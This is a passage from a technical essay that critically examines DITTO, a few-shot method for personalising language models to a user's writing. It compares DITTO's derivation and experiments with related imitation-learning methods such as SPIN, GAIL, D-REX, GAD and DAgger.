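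Even 500 labelled pairs of samples from the original Mistral model brought no improvement relative to DITTO. Labels helped when the samples came from a model already fine-tuned on the four demonstrations, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500 pairs.

A likely explanation is that the original model never wrote anything close to what the user wanted. Choosing the better of two generic emails gives little information about how to write an informal one, whereas a demonstration shows it directly. DITTO's assumption that the demonstration always wins is also safest at this stage, because the demonstration is clearly better than every sample. Once the model writes more like the user, that assumption becomes less reliable, and a person's choice between two samples becomes more informative.

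Shaikh and colleagues call the experiment a preliminary approximation, and it involved only one person and two prompts. With 20 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 11 points. One person's emails are weak evidence for their claim that the result is especially damning for methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model judges its own samples against written principles. The count also leaves out effort, since writing an email takes longer than choosing between two.

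### Ranking later checkpoints above earlier ones

DITTO's inter-checkpoint comparisons separately assume that the model's average reward rises from each checkpoint to the next. Shaikh and colleagues included these comparisons because ranking only the demonstrations above everything else makes all other text less probable, which can cause overfitting when there are few demonstrations. Ranking later samples above earlier ones as well lets the implicit reward rise gradually towards the demonstrations. Shaikh and colleagues do not guarantee that the model improves every round, but they suggest that the convexity of the reward-modelling and policy objectives may explain why it usually did.

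In the paper's own measurements, later checkpoints were not always better. On the CMCC texts, the win rate fell by 3.4% in the second round, then climbed to 31.5% above its first-round level by the fourth. With more than six rounds, it declined again. If the checkpoint after round two was worse than the one after round one, one of the six pairings of checkpoints in a four-round run had the wrong order on average. That would affect only about a dozen comparisons out of 960. A long run would be riskier, because once the model starts to get worse, the method ranks every new checkpoint above better ones.

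The idea of ranking a learner's attempts by age goes back to T-REX, which *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced for simulated robots and Atari games. T-REX learns a reward from ranked recordings of behaviour and trains a new policy on it. In one experiment, the researchers took recordings from successive stages of a robot controller's training and ranked them by age alone. The new policy travelled further than the best recording in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, with a four-legged robot, T-REX failed even with the true ranking. In a separate test on a hopping robot, it tolerated up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order.

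But the controller in that experiment trained on the true reward, so its later attempts had a good chance of being better, whereas DITTO's checkpoints train on DITTO's own labels. If the model started to exaggerate a user's slang, later checkpoints would exaggerate it more than earlier ones, and the inter-checkpoint comparisons would rank the more exaggerated samples higher and push the model further in the same direction.

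Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, found a safer way to produce rankings, called D-REX. They cloned a policy from the demonstrations, then made it worse by replacing more and more of its actions with random ones. They ranked behaviour with less noise above behaviour with more. They also tested the assumption that noise makes performance worse on two robot tasks and seven Atari games, and performance fell almost steadily as the noise increased. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) cautions that this may not hold in more complex domains. Still, we can be more confident that random actions make a policy worse than that another round of training makes it better.

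Policies trained with D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, all except Pong. Many Atari games give more points to players who last longer, so Brown and colleagues checked whether D-REX had merely learned to reward survival. They trained another policy that earned one point for every moment it stayed in the game. It scored 0 on the racing game Enduro and 1 on the submarine game Seaquest, where D-REX scored 248 and 801, so D-REX had clearly learned something more from the rankings. But the survival policy also beat the best demonstration in three of the seven Atari games, so D-REX's success in those three is weaker evidence that it inferred the demonstrator's goal.

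DITTO adapts a framework from Sikchi and colleagues that trains a reward function to satisfy rankings between policies and trains a policy to score well on that reward. They created extra rankings by blending the learner's recordings with the expert's in different proportions. In a control experiment, these rankings made training steadier and faster than comparisons between expert and learner alone. Overall, though, they describe the extra rankings' contribution as relatively small and attribute most of the improvement to their loss function, the range of the reward and how often the reward and policy update.

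Automatic rankings can make a reward easier to optimise, but they add no new information about what the expert wants. In Sikchi and colleagues' experiments, automatic rankings were not enough for two difficult tasks, opening a door and turning a pen in a robot hand, but ten recordings ranked by the true reward were enough. DITTO's comparisons between checkpoints are also automatic, and removing them lowered its win rate by only two points.

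Wrong rankings may also do limited harm as long as the expert is still ranked highest. On the door task, Sikchi and colleagues scrambled 60% of the extra comparisons, and the learner still came close to the expert. They suggest that the extra comparisons only shape the reward and leave the expert's behaviour optimal. DITTO has a similar safeguard, because a demonstration is the preferred output in about 90% of DITTO's comparisons.

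### Can the model surpass the user?

Shaikh and colleagues write that the imitation view lets them prove that DITTO can do better than the demonstrator. They offer this as one reason why it outperforms SFT, which only mimics the demonstrations. The proof starts from their Proposition B.1, which is the earlier formula for the penalised objective $\mathcal J$ with its constant term written as the score of the best policy, $\pi^*$:

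$$\mathcal J(\pi)=\mathcal J(\pi^*)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

A policy's score, which is its average reward minus the KL penalty, therefore falls short of the best possible score by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$.

Write $\hat\pi$ for the policy that DITTO learns and $\mathcal D_E$ for the set of demonstrations. By Lemma 3.1, the learned policy earns a higher average reward than the demonstrations, $\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r]>\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_E}[r]$, if

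$$\mathcal J(\pi^*)-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_E}[r]>\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This looks like a test that we could apply to find out whether DITTO will succeed. To see what it amounts to, move the divergences to the left and the demonstrations' reward to the right:

$$\mathcal J(\pi^*)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})>\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_E}[r].$$

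By Proposition B.1, the first two terms equal $\mathcal J(\hat\pi)$, which is $\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ by definition. The penalty cancels against the third term and leaves

$$\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r]>\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_E}[r].$$

The lemma is true, but its condition only restates its conclusion that the model surpasses the demonstrations.

The earlier example of a model with two possible emails illustrates this. Suppose training raises the probability of the email in the user's manner from 0.1 to 0.6. That email is worth 1 and the generic one 0, so the learned policy's average reward is 0.6. With $\beta=0.5$, $\mathcal J(\pi^*)$ is 0.247, and the learned policy's divergence is 0.045 from $\pi^*$ and 0.751 from the reference. The left side of the rearranged condition is $0.247-0.022+0.375=0.6$, which equals the average reward.

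Shaikh and colleagues adapted the lemma from a theorem by Brown and colleagues that does have content. Let $V$ be the total reward that a policy earns over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. For a reward built from weighted features, the learner is certain to beat the demonstrations if

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\mathcal D_E)>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\pi^*$ is now the best policy under the true reward, $\epsilon_r$ is the largest error in the learned reward, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how much the learner's behaviour differs from the best policy's. The demonstrations must be far enough below the best possible performance to leave room for these errors. With $\gamma=0.99$, for example, a reward error of 0.01 means that they must fall short by more than 2. DITTO's version has no separate term for errors in the learned reward, although those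 errors are the main worry when the reward comes from seven emails.

Shaikh and colleagues also give a more useful sufficient condition. The learned policy surpasses the demonstrations if it is closer to $\pi^*$ than to the reference model and $\mathcal J(\pi^*)$ exceeds the demonstrations' average reward. Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the user's true reward, not for the reward that fits the labels. But the paper doesn't show that DITTO's training brings the model that close to $\pi^*$.

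The claim also conflicts with the argument for the labels. If the demonstrator maximises average reward, no policy can surpass it. The conflict may be avoidable, because the lemma compares the model with the finite set $\mathcal D_E$, whose average reward may fall below the demonstrator's. In the earlier example, the user's emails are worth 2.6 on average, but about one in six sets of seven would contain at most one careful email and average no more than 1.6. A model that learned to write as well as the user does on average would then surpass the demonstrations but not the user.

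This answer works only if we give up the literal version of step 1, in which every demonstration is already the best possible email. It also gives no reason to prefer DITTO to SFT. Brown and colleagues note that even a cloned policy may slightly outperform its demonstrator if the demonstrator's mistakes are random, because the clone can average them out.

D-REX could outperform its demonstrators because they were mediocre by design and its rankings didn't put them above the final policy. It learned a reward from deliberately worsened behaviour, fixed that reward, and trained a new policy to maximize it. DITTO keeps sampling from the model and ranks the demonstrations above every sample. If the model wrote a better email than the user's, that email would become a losing sample in the next round.

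Chen and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about SPIN, which uses the same kind of comparison. They write that a fixed target distribution "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the model, and suggest changing the target over time to get past it. Their conclusion fits the training procedure better than the claim that DITTO can surpass its demonstrator. The main theorem of Sikchi and colleagues also bounds the difference between learner and expert in both directions, so it guarantees that the learner comes close to the expert, not that it does better.

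None of the DITTO experiments tests whether the model surpasses the user. The GPT-4 judge rewarded resemblance to the author's own text, so the best possible result was to be indistinguishable from the author. Participants in the user study compared the outputs of different methods but hadn't written their own emails for the test prompts. A direct test would have them write those emails and later choose between their own and DITTO's without knowing which was which.

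## The two-player game between reward and policy

Adversarial imitation is a game between a reward and a policy. It requires knowing which email in a pair the user supplied, but not which one is better. Both DITTO and SPIN follow from this game, although neither has a separate reward network.

### A classifier's output as the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, developed the method (GAIL) for simulated control tasks. They took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In GAIL the generator is a policy, and the discriminator classifies pairs of a situation $s$ and an action $a$. Its output $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that the pair came from the learner and not from the expert. The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

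$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big].$$

In each round, the policy acts in the simulator, the discriminator takes a gradient step on the new behaviour and the expert's recordings, and the policy takes a small reinforcement learning step with $-\log D$ as its reward. The expert does nothing during training. If the discriminator is always optimal, the policy minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its behaviour and the expert's, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that is zero only when the two match.

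Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks. On most of the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few recordings it had. On a simulated humanoid it matched the expert, while behaviour cloning never got past 60%. But on Reacher, another simulated task, cloning needed fewer recordings than GAIL. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as training the expert from the true reward had. For a language model, practice means generating samples, which takes computing time but doesn't take any of the user's time.

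### The ideal reward is a density ratio

An example in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) makes it easy to compute what a score learns when it is trained only to rank demonstrations above samples. In the example, one prompt has two possible types of reply. Type A could be an informal email and type B a tidy one. The demonstrator writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the model does the reverse.

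If we draw one demonstration and one sample at random, 64% of pairs have an A as the demonstration and a B as the sample, so A wins. In 4%, the demonstration is a B and the sample is an A, so B wins. The other 32% contain two replies of the same type and carry no information about which type should score higher. A therefore beats B 16 times as often as it loses to B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds of 16 to 1 correspond to a reward gap of $\log 16\approx2.77$.

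The same argument works for any number of replies. Ma and colleagues assume a finite set of replies, each with positive probability under both the demonstrator $p_E$ and the distribution of negatives $q$, and they allow any function as the reward. For a fixed prompt, consider two replies $i$ and $j$ and write $d=r_i-r_j$. Their contribution to the average Bradley-Terry loss is

$$g(d)=p_E(i)\,q(j)\log(1+e^{-d})+p_E(j)\,q(i)\log(1+e^{d}).$$

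This function is strictly convex, so it has at most one minimum. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$p_E(i)\,q(j)\,\sigma(-d)=p_E(j)\,q(i)\,\sigma(d).$$

Since $\sigma(d)/\sigma(-d)=e^d$, the minimum is at

$$d=\log\frac{p_E(i)}{q(i)}-\log\frac{p_E(j)}{q(j)}.$$

Every pair of replies sets a condition of this kind, and a single reward satisfies them all at once:

$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p_E(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x).$$

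It minimises each pair's contribution separately, so it also minimises the total. Only the constant $c(x)$ remains free, because adding the same amount to every reply's reward leaves the gaps unchanged.

The ideal reward thus measures how much more often the demonstrator writes a reply than the model that supplies the negatives does, so it depends on the model as much as on the user. If the model wrote A only 5% of the time, the gap would grow to $\log 76\approx4.33$, even though the user's habits were the same. If the model wrote A 80% of the time, as the user does, the gap would be zero.

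GAIL's discriminator contains the same ratio. When each action is a whole reply, the best discriminator is $D=\pi/(\pi+p_E)$, so its log-odds in favour of the expert, $\log\frac{1-D}{D}$, equal $\log(p_E/\pi)$. GAIL gives the policy the reward $-\log D=\log(1+p_E/\pi)$, which is a compressed version of this log-ratio. In the example, the reward is 1.61 for A and 0.22 for B, so A still ranks above B, but the gap is half as large.

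The theorem applies to unlimited data, but there are only seven emails. The samples are unlikely to repeat any of them word for word, so a flexible enough reward can score the emails above every sample by an arbitrarily large margin, and the loss has no minimum. The reward learned in practice therefore depends on how the network generalises and when training stops.

### From the game to DITTO

Shaikh and colleagues set up the game with two players. The reward player looks for a reward $r$ that fits the comparisons, and the policy player looks for the policy that maximises $\mathcal J(\pi,r)$, the average reward minus the KL penalty. Written as one nested problem, this is

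$$\min_r\;-\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D^{\pi}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad\pi=\arg\max_{\pi'}\mathcal J(\pi',r).$$

The superscript in $\mathcal D^\pi$ marks the comparisons as online, since the samples in them come from the policy.

Solving this game directly would require running reinforcement learning to convergence every time the reward changed. The closed form given earlier avoids this because it gives the best policy for any reward. Each policy is also the best one for its own implicit reward, so searching over rewards is the same as searching over policies. Substituting the implicit reward into the reward player's loss, as in the derivation of DPO, gives the DPO loss on comparisons that change as the model does. A single network then serves as both players, since its probabilities define a reward for which it is already the best policy.

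The substitution does not account for the policy's effect on which samples are in the data. DITTO holds its 70 samples fixed for ten gradient steps and then draws new ones. Backpropagating through the sampling as well would be a mistake, because samples with a high implicit reward add the most to the loss. The model could lower the loss by generating them less often, but the policy player is supposed to generate them more often.

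### From the game to SPIN

Chen and colleagues begin with a distance between distributions, the integral probability metric. Choose a class of functions $\mathcal F$, find the function whose average differs most between the two distributions, and take that difference as the distance. In round $t+1$ of SPIN, the function has to separate the dataset's replies from those of the previous model $\pi_t$:

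$$f_{t+1}=\arg\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim p_E}[f(x,y)]-\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_t}[f(x,y')].$$

In the example with two reply types, this difference is $0.6\,(f(A)-f(B))$. It shows that A should score higher than B but not by how much, since a larger gap is always better. Chen and colleagues note that training on it would drive the score of the model's replies towards minus infinity. They replace the difference with a loss $\ell(f(x,y)-f(x,y'))$, where $\ell$ is convex and decreasing, and choose the logistic loss, $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, so if $f$ is flexible enough, the best $f$ has $f(A)-f(B)=2.77$.

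The other player is the opponent, which generates the replies. For the next round it should write replies that score well on $f_{t+1}$ without moving too far from $\pi_t$, so it maximises $\mathbb E_\pi[f_{t+1}]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_t)$. The solution is proportional to $\pi_t\,e^{f_{t+1}/\beta}$. Perhaps no setting of the network's weights produces exactly that distribution, so Chen and colleagues choose the class of functions to rule the problem out. They only admit scores of the form

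$$f(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Once training has found the best score in this class, the network that defines it is already the opponent for the next round. The two steps merge into one loss. It has the same form as the DPO loss, with the previous model $\pi_t$ in the place of DPO's fixed reference model.

If $\beta=1$ and $f_{t+1}$ is the ideal score $\log(p_E/\pi_t)$, the opponent's objective simplifies, up to a constant:

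$$\mathbb E_\pi\left[\log\frac{p_E}{\pi_t}\right]-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_t)=-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|p_E).$$

The best next model is the demonstrator, so in the example the model would go from 20% A to 80% A in one round. A smaller $\beta$ would move it past 80%. The objective is the KL divergence with its arguments in the opposite order from SFT's. Sun and van der Schaar list an earlier adversarial method, AIRL, that minimises the same divergence, and another, FAIRL, that minimises SFT's. All of these methods compare the expert with the learner through the density ratio, but they apply different functions to it.

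### Where the two derivations part

DITTO and SPIN use the same closed form, the same substitution, and the same final loss. In practice, their design choices differ mostly because the score represents something different in each derivation.

In DITTO, by Shaikh and colleagues, $r$ is the user's reward. The training data can include any comparison that agrees with this reward, including comparisons between checkpoints. In SPIN, by Chen and colleagues, $f$ is the degree of belief that a reply came from the dataset. Ranking one checkpoint above another has no meaning in that game, and SPIN doesn't do it. The two methods also use the KL penalty for different reasons. DITTO inherits it from RLHF, where it helps preserve the original model's abilities, so the reference model stays frozen. SPIN adds it to keep each opponent close to the previous one, so the reference model must change every round.

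The density-ratio theorem supports SPIN's interpretation. When all the negatives come from the current model, the loss rewards whatever the user writes more often than the model does, whether or not the user values it. The density ratio would match the user's reward if the user's emails were distributed like the model's own samples, reweighted by the exponential of that reward. Even then, the match would hold only while the negatives came from that same model. Calling the score a reward for quality therefore requires an additional assumption about the user.

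### Keeping a separate discriminator

Other researchers have kept the reward and the policy as separate models. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a small student model to imitate a teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which supplies text but not its probabilities. In their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each complete reply a single score. It learns to score the teacher's reply above the student's, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The student writes eight replies to each prompt, and reinforcement learning makes those that score above the group's average more probable.

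GAD beat SFT on the same replies for all five students tested. Training used 200,000 prompts, with one pass to prepare both networks and two passes of the game. GPT-4o scored the models' answers against its own, with 50 meaning equally good. On prompts like those in training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 48.7 before either method, 49.2 with SFT and 50.8 with GAD. Its average on three other prompt collections stayed at 48.3 with SFT and rose to 50.0 with GAD. The 14-billion-parameter version scored slightly higher than its teacher, 52.1 against 51.7.

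Longer replies may explain some of GAD's lead over SFT. On the first set of prompts, the 7B student's replies averaged 414 tokens after GAD, compared with 320 after SFT and 329 for the teacher, and language models used as judges often favour longer answers. Human annotators also preferred GAD's replies, but length could have swayed them too. Ma and colleagues, who propose training the discriminator on stored negatives as well as new ones, reran GAD with two students and three judges, and found that its average lead over SFT ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points. In one of their runs, GAD's discriminator still picked out the teacher's reply 89% of the time on average, so the student's replies remained easy to distinguish from the teacher's.

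When the reward and the policy are separate networks, one can become too strong for the other. When Ye and colleagues skipped the discriminator's preparation, the 7B student finished at 49.0, no better than SFT. Skipping the student's preparation gave 49.7, probably because the discriminator could separate the replies too easily at the start. Doubling the discriminator's size made a 3B student worse. DITTO and SPIN avoid this problem because they use a single network for both roles.

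SeqGAN combined a discriminator with reinforcement learning to train text generators adversarially in 2017, before any of these methods. Its discriminator, like GAIL's, classifies one example at a time. Ye and colleagues found that using this kind of discriminator instead of one that compares pairs lowered the 3B student's score from 48.9 to 47.9. So the pairwise loss that DITTO and SPIN share with DPO also seems to be a good choice for a separate discriminator.

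### Learning to reason from answers alone

A separate score is most useful where the DPO loss is hard to compute. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains models to reason before they answer, using expert answers that don't include reasoning. The DPO loss requires the probability of an answer, which for these models is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it. That sum is too large to compute. Reinforcement learning avoids it because it only needs to sample an answer and score it.

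In RARO, a critic reads the expert's answer and the model's, reasons about them, and either says which is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for being right, the policy earns one when the critic mistakes the policy's answer for the expert's, and both earn something for a tie. The critic and the policy share one set of weights, so RARO trains a single network, as DITTO does. The two methods differ in how they judge answers. DITTO uses a formula that ties the score to the policy's probabilities, whereas RARO's critic writes out a judgement that can depend on anything in the two answers.

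Cai and colleagues compared RARO with three rounds of DPO in which the expert's answer was always ranked above a fresh model sample, a setup close to SPIN.

| | Countdown (1.5B model) | DeepMath (7B) | Poetry (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Three rounds of DPO | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

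In Countdown, the model must make 24 from four numbers, and DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. Both columns show the percentage of correct answers. The poetry column shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

RARO wins easily, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using separate scores instead of implicit ones. The DPO runs started from the SFT model, which had learned to answer without reasoning, so much of the difference probably comes from the reasoning itself. DPO came much closer to RARO on poetry with a 3B model, where it raised GPT-5's average score for the poems from SFT's 57.4 to 69.8, compared with RARO's 71.9. These results give little reason to expect a separate critic to beat DITTO on short emails, which a model can write without a chain of reasoning.

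A separate score can also have several parts. In *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues train models that answer questions about images, using one discriminator for the description of the image and another for the reasoning. They also drop the KL penalty because it would keep the model close to its SFT version, and they want to undo some of what SFT did. Adding this stage between SFT and ordinary reinforcement learning raised average accuracy by 4.4 points for a 4B model and 6.0 for an 8B one. DITTO's implicit reward has no separate parts to adjust because it is computed from the probability of the whole email.

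### Is the merged game still adversarial?

One could object that the substitution removes the game. Each round of DITTO or SPIN trains one network to minimize one loss on fixed data, as in supervised training. No DPO step is meant to make a discriminator's task harder, as the policy's steps in GAIL are.

The objection is right about a single round, but the reward's fit can change between rounds. In the example, the reward that best fits the first comparisons has an average loss of 0.37, compared with 0.69 for a reward that scores everything equally. Suppose the model then moves to 80% A, the best policy for that reward when $\beta=1$. On new samples, the same reward has a loss of 0.93, worse than scoring everything equally, because A now loses to B as often as it wins. The reward no longer fits because the policy has improved, so it has to be learned again. DITTO would start its next round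 at a loss of 0.93 because its frozen reference preserves the old implicit reward, while SPIN would start at 0.69 because its new reference resets that reward to zero.

GAD shows what can happen without this correction. Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator on samples from a student after SFT, froze it, and then trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens that scored well but looked nothing like the teacher's. The discriminator's training data had contained no such replies, so it had not learned to score them low. When they kept updating the discriminator instead, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

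DPO on a single batch of samples would therefore be adversarial only in its derivation. GAD is adversarial at every step because each update uses new samples. DITTO draws samples four times in 40 steps, so only the last three draws can correct the reward for changes in the model.

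## What online means, and the difference from supervised fine-tuning

### Asking the expert again

Online imitation learning can mean two things. In the older sense, the expert keeps helping after training has begun, as in Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm. DAgger first trains a policy on recordings of the expert. The policy then acts by itself, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. DAgger adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data collected so far, and repeats the cycle.

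One test of DAgger used the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human driver as the expert. A policy trained only on the driver's own laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track.

The guarantee behind DAgger comes from the theory of online learning, in which a learner faces a new loss in every round. Let $d_{\pi_i}$ be the distribution of situations that the policy of round $i$ reaches, and let $\ell(s,\pi)$ measure how badly a policy $\pi$ matches the expert's answer in situation $s$. The loss for round $i$ is $\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb E_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$. A learner has no regret if, over $N$ rounds,

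$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\min_\pi\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\pi)+\gamma_N,\qquad \gamma_N\to0.$$

Retraining on all the data in every round achieves this when the loss is strongly convex. The left side is the average of the $N$ policies' losses, each measured in the situations that policy reached, so at least one policy has a loss no larger than the right side. Therefore, if some policy can match the expert well in all the situations visited, DAgger finds one that does well in the situations it reaches.

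Let $\epsilon$ be that policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues show that over $T$ steps its total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. In the earlier 300-token email example, that is at most 0.3 extra mistakes when $u=1$, instead of up to 90. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ when a single mistake ruins everything after it, and then the advantage disappears.

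### Sampling without asking

DITTO and SPIN are online only in the newer sense. The model keeps producing new samples, but the user stops contributing before training starts. To run DAgger on emails, the user would have to read the model's unfinished emails and supply the next word at every point. For DITTO's 280 samples, at 300 tokens each, that means about 84,000 answers.

DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over, because it depends on those answers. A losing sample shows what the model wrote, but not where the user would have written something else, so training never measures $\epsilon$, the error rate on the model's own text.

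Substituting DITTO's ranking loss for $\ell$ doesn't repair the argument. In DAgger, a low loss means the policy agrees with the expert, whereas a low ranking loss on new samples means the implicit reward still separates them from the demonstrations, so the model has not yet matched the user. Even a no-regret learner for this loss would have no bound on its mistakes. DAgger also needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, which would be hundreds for an email, and DITTO has four.

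The usual argument for DAgger is also weaker for language models. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a kart can steer back onto the track, but a language model can't normally delete a token it has written. Foster and colleagues cite theoretical results in which learners that practise without asking the expert again depend less on the length of the task than cloning does. But those results would have to be established separately for DITTO and SPIN, and the reference to online learning in DITTO's derivation doesn't do that.

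### The first step is an SFT step

At the start of SPIN's first round, the current model, the reference model and the source of the negatives are all the same model, $\pi$. Every implicit reward is zero, so every pair has a weight of one half in the DPO gradient. The average update direction for one prompt is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim p_E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big]\Big).$$

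The second expectation is zero, because

$$\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x)=\sum_{y'}\nabla\pi(y'\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

What remains is $\beta/2$ times the SFT update. The negatives contribute nothing on average.

The negatives cancel out on average, even though each one pushes down the probability of a particular email. In the earlier example, the user writes an informal email 80% of the time and the model does so 20% of the time. Suppose training adjusts the log-odds of the informal type. A tidy negative raises these log-odds by 0.2, and an informal negative lowers them by 0.8, but the model writes four tidy emails for every informal one, so the changes cancel. If training pushes down every reply in proportion to how often the model writes it, the probabilities stay the same because they still have to sum to one.

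The factor $\beta/2$ matters little. With $\beta=0.05$ it makes the gradient 40 times smaller than in SFT, but a higher learning rate can compensate, and optimisers such as Adam largely cancel constant factors. The identity holds for any set of demonstrations, including seven emails, because it relies only on averaging over the samples. If an SFT step would make the model more likely to reproduce those emails, this step would too.

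Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, proved a parallel result for noise-contrastive estimation ten years before SPIN. This method trains a model $p_m$ by using it to classify examples as real data or as noise from a fixed distribution $p_g$. The classifier's probability that an example is real is $p_m/(p_m+p_g)$. Researchers had suggested using a preliminary model of the data as the noise, since unstructured noise is too easy to recognise. Goodfellow went further and copied the model into the noise distribution after every step. The average gradient is then exactly half the gradient of maximum likelihood, for the same reason as above.

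The two methods still have different objectives. Maximum likelihood maximizes one fixed function. Goodfellow's method uses a new function at each step, and its value is always $-2\log2$ because a model can't be distinguished from its own copy. SPIN's loss likewise starts every round at $\log 2\approx0.69$, so you can't tell from that starting value whether the model is improving.

Goodfellow also showed that the equivalence fails when a generator is trained against a separate discriminator. To follow the maximum likelihood gradient, the generator would need a reward of $p_E/\pi$ for each sample, but the original game uses $\log(1+p_E/\pi)$, which has the same form as GAIL's reward. The equivalence with SFT therefore applies to DITTO and SPIN, because they train the model through the score it defines, but not to methods such as GAD.

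Swamy and colleagues prove a version of the identity for SPIN with the linear loss $\ell(z)=-z$, which gives every pair the same weight throughout training. If the samples come from the current model at every step, the update therefore equals SFT's however far the model has moved from its reference, and generating the samples only adds compute. Chen and colleagues rejected this loss because of runaway scores, which arise when the samples stay fixed.

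### How the methods move away from SFT

The exact identity applies to very little of the actual training. Only the first of SPIN's thousands of gradient steps meets all the conditions, because the later rounds reuse older negatives. DITTO's first step meets them if the reference is the model after the brief SFT, but not if it is the original model.

SPIN's largest departure is probably the number of steps between sets of samples. Suppose the samples come from the model that writes informally 20% of the time, and training with $\beta=0.1$ has already raised that share to 80%. The model now matches the user, so SFT would stop. But the old samples are still mostly tidy emails, and the push towards informality is still 84% as strong as at the start. Negatives from earlier checkpoints similarly push up whatever the model now writes more often than it used to, so training continues in the direction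 the model has already moved.

A frozen reference works against this movement. Suppose that the samples are always new but the model has moved away from its reference. For a given demonstration $y$, a sample $y'$ has the weight

$$w(y')=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y')-\hat r(x,y)\big),$$

which is larger for samples with a higher implicit reward. Since the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the model's own samples is zero, we can subtract the average weight $\bar w$ without changing anything, and the negative part of the update becomes

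$$-\beta\,\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi}\big[(w(y')-\bar w)\,\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big].$$

This no longer cancels. Replies whose probability has risen most relative to the reference have above-average weights, so the update lowers their probability and raises that of replies that have fallen relative to the reference.

The user in the example writes informally 80% of the time. Suppose the frozen reference does so 20% of the time and the current model 40%. With $\beta=1$, the demonstrations push the log-odds of an informal email up by 0.127, and the negatives push them down by 0.055, against the change the user would want. But with DITTO's $\beta$ of 0.05, the negatives cancel only 1.5% of the demonstrations' push.

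When the implicit rewards are small, $\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12+\tfrac z4$, and the negative part is approximately

$$-\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

New negatives with a frozen reference therefore act much like a KL penalty on top of SFT. The demonstrations' weights also shift slightly toward those whose probability the model has raised least. Swamy and colleagues describe both SFT and preference training with an objective of this kind, which combines the divergence from the data with a penalty for leaving the reference. Near the reference, DITTO's newest samples mostly restrain the model, so any push beyond SFT has to come from reused or older samples.

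Finally, the cancellation holds on average over all the emails the model could write. With new samples at every step, the few samples drawn would differ from that average by random noise. But DITTO trains on the same 70 samples for ten steps, so the noise can accumulate into a consistent push against those particular emails.

### Should fresh samples help at all?

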